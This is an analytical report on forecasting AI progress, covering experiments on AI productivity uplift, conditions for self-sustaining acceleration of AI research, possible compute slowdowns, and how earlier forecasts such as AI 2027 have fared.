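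Later answers from employees have continued the trend. Starting from 4x in March 2026 and doubling every 3.5 months, the formula gives 13x for October, and in informal polls that month staff estimated their speedup at about 12x. But METR estimated that AI had made Anthropic's model development only about 1.8 times as fast. The formula may therefore predict employees' reported speedups well but the company's output poorly.

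The group also tried a forecast based on revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three forecasts. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates.

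### Relating output to effective compute

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Yale economist Ali Merali measured how people's speed changes with the language model they use. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and earned a bonus for each translation that expert graders scored at least six out of seven.

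Translators without AI took ten minutes per text, and those with AI took 31% less time on average. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute reduced the time by a further 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. Merali's alternative regression, which uses the logarithm of time, implies a reduction of about 9%. The gain was much larger for translators slower than the median on a first task without AI (21.1%) than for the faster half (4.9%).

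For a second experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes and included revising a financial report, analysing a statistical test and making slides. Merali again assigned each person one of 13 models or no AI, and paid double for work that experienced professionals graded at least five out of seven.

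People took 8% less time to finish for each year later that their model was released. A tenfold increase in training compute reduced the time by about 6%, but the p-value is 0.31, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but the interval is so wide that the data barely constrain this split.

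The yearly gain was 10.7% on analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, it was 4.8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants used the models through a plain text chat with almost no access to tools, so these results are weak evidence about coding agents.

Merali also compared the work of people using AI with the work of the models alone. On the analysis and writing tasks, the models' grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best exceeded six out of seven. People using the models scored about 4.3 regardless of which model they had, because they improved the weaker models' work but made the best models' work worse. If people at real companies do the same, better models will save them time without improving what they deliver, at least until they learn when to leave the model's answer unchanged.

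From these results, Merali forecasts that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. People with AI in the experiment earned 81% more per minute than people without it, before bonuses. With an 8% yearly reduction in task time, that advantage grows to 175% after five years, which Merali takes as the average for the decade. Applying it to 19.9% of tasks, with labour receiving 57% of income, gives

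0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 19.9%

This is too high even on Merali's own inputs. Hulten's theorem uses the logarithm of the speedup, so the calculation should use ln 2.75, which is 1.01, rather than 1.75. That correction lowers the total to 11.5%. Merali also assumes that companies will find AI profitable for every task it can affect, because running a model costs so little. If AI is profitable for only 23% of those tasks, as Acemoglu assumes, the total falls to 2.6%. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the direction of the yearly gain than for any figure for the whole economy.

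### Forecasts for the example team

The example team's coding speedup is 1.25x on its usual mix of changes, so the team finishes about 44 changes a week instead of 40. The table projects that speedup forward using each of the trends above, assuming that design, meetings and operations grow in proportion to output and that reviewers keep up.

| Assumed trend | Coding speedup after one year | After two years | Changes a week after one year | After two years |
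|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time falls 8% a year (Merali) | 1.4x | 1.5x | 45 | 46 |
| Time horizon doubles every 4 months | 1.9x | 2.8x | 49 | 54 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months | 2.3x | 8.0x | 52 | 62 |

The two-year forecasts of coding speedup differ by more than a factor of five, but the forecasts of finished changes differ by only a third. The team's manager can therefore plan staffing without knowing which trend will hold, unless AI also starts to speed up the rest of the work.

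The middle row rises slowly because the time spent instructing and checking still limits the speedup to 4x. The bottom row does not include that limit. To reach 8x, the team would have to cut instructing and checking to less than an eighth of the time the work takes by hand, so a forecaster who uses the uplift trend should be able to explain how the team would do that.

### Whether progress could sustain its own acceleration

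All these trends would steepen if AI sped up its own development enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the effect would have to be for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Their condition is

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1

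The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The last factor is the slope of 6.5 discussed earlier. The condition holds if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

To see why, suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, which adds 0.065 ECI points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by 1%, and the extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 1%. If each point adds less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, and the effect dies out.

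Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any uplift. If uplift has since grown from 1x (no effect) to 4x, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%.

| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2x | 4% |
| 4x | 9% |
| 8x | 13% |
| 11.7x | 15% (the threshold) |

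Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate. The figure also applies only to people's work, which is one input to research alongside computing power. If that work accounts for half of research effort, a 4x uplift doubles total effort, and the gain per point falls to 4%.

The threshold is uncertain too. The calculation combines a slope of 6.5 with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, but the consistent pairs of slope and progress from the section on equal compute give thresholds of 21% (slope 6.5, progress 2.2x), 13% (slope 4.5, progress 6.2x) and 11% (slope 3.2, progress 24x). The 9% is below all three, though only slightly below the 11%.

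The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift really tripled from 4x to 12x, as the October polls suggest, the gain per point passed 15% unless the newer model was more than seven ECI points better. But the poll answers were informal, and Anthropic's overall pace of progress rose by much less. The calculation is therefore good evidence that the condition didn't hold on average up to mid-2026, but it tells us little about the newest models.

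Meeting the condition would not guarantee that the acceleration lasted. Suppose a training process splits its computing equally between two steps, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times more efficient, and improving the step further can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also think AI progress could accelerate in tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, without accelerating in most other work. A forecast of economic output would then be wrong even if the forecast of benchmark scores was right.

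### What could slow the trends

Growth in computing power may slow. Whitfill and colleagues argue that time horizons grow in proportion to the compute used for research and training, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons. A horizon that doubles every four months would then double every eight. Going from a 16-hour horizon to one month of work (167 hours) would take 27 months instead of 14.

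Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding targets are delayed longer because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins. These dates are outdated because they assume that horizons double every seven months. On a faster trend, AI reaches more targets before 2028, but the delay to the remaining ones could still be long.

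As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose fairly steadily with compute across about four orders of magnitude but levelled off somewhat at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

The argument assumes that experiments limit progress and that extra research labour, human or AI, does little to speed it up. The AI Futures Project assumes nearly the opposite, and the evidence on how well research labour can replace computing power is inconclusive. Allowing for AI researchers could change the result substantially, but allowing for human researchers makes little difference, because halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of horizons by about 45%.

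Compute growth could also slow for reasons outside the companies' control. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 US data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Naam objects that forecasters are extending the wrong trend, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. In September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat for the year. In November, with newer data, he made the weaker claim that the length of task OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time had grown far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's early forecasts implied.

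OpenAI's figures for shorter tasks show faster improvement over a longer period. The success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks has doubled since March. On a curve fitted to OpenAI's results, that equals a little over two doublings of the time horizon in at most eight months, roughly the pace of METR's trend. Both results can be right, because Naam's covers 80% reliability over a few months and OpenAI's covers tasks that models still fail more than half the time. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to treat benchmark time horizons as horizons at work, but a weaker reason to expect progress at work to stall.

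### How earlier forecasts have done

The most closely tracked forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding by the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and their group's August update gives a range of 70% to 90%.

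If progress is slower than a scenario predicted, a forecaster can estimate a new date for a milestone by lengthening the time the scenario allowed in proportion. *AI 2027* allowed 1.75 years from publication to automated coding. At 75% of the predicted pace, that becomes 2.33 years, which moves the date to mid-2027. At 60%, the date moves to early 2028.

The measures varied widely around the average. Relative to the scenario, uplift had advanced much more slowly than most of the others, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its starting level. This is a reason for caution about the August model, which relies on the same quantity. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen.

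Lifland had expected the group's earlier model to be too optimistic. Its forecast for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder was December 2028, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with this technology would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

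The new forecast depends heavily on a few recent data points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, but otherwise continued at its old pace. Unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer, but outsiders can't test them. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that METR's report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

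Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's central estimate was well above Greenblatt's range, although the low end of METR's range matches the top of Greenblatt's.

Kokotajlo twice moved his expected dates more than a year earlier in 2026, after *AI 2027* had proved too fast on most measures. The errors have gone in both directions, so there is no simple correction for the next forecast. Most of the graded predictions concern capabilities and computing power, so they are a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast finished work.
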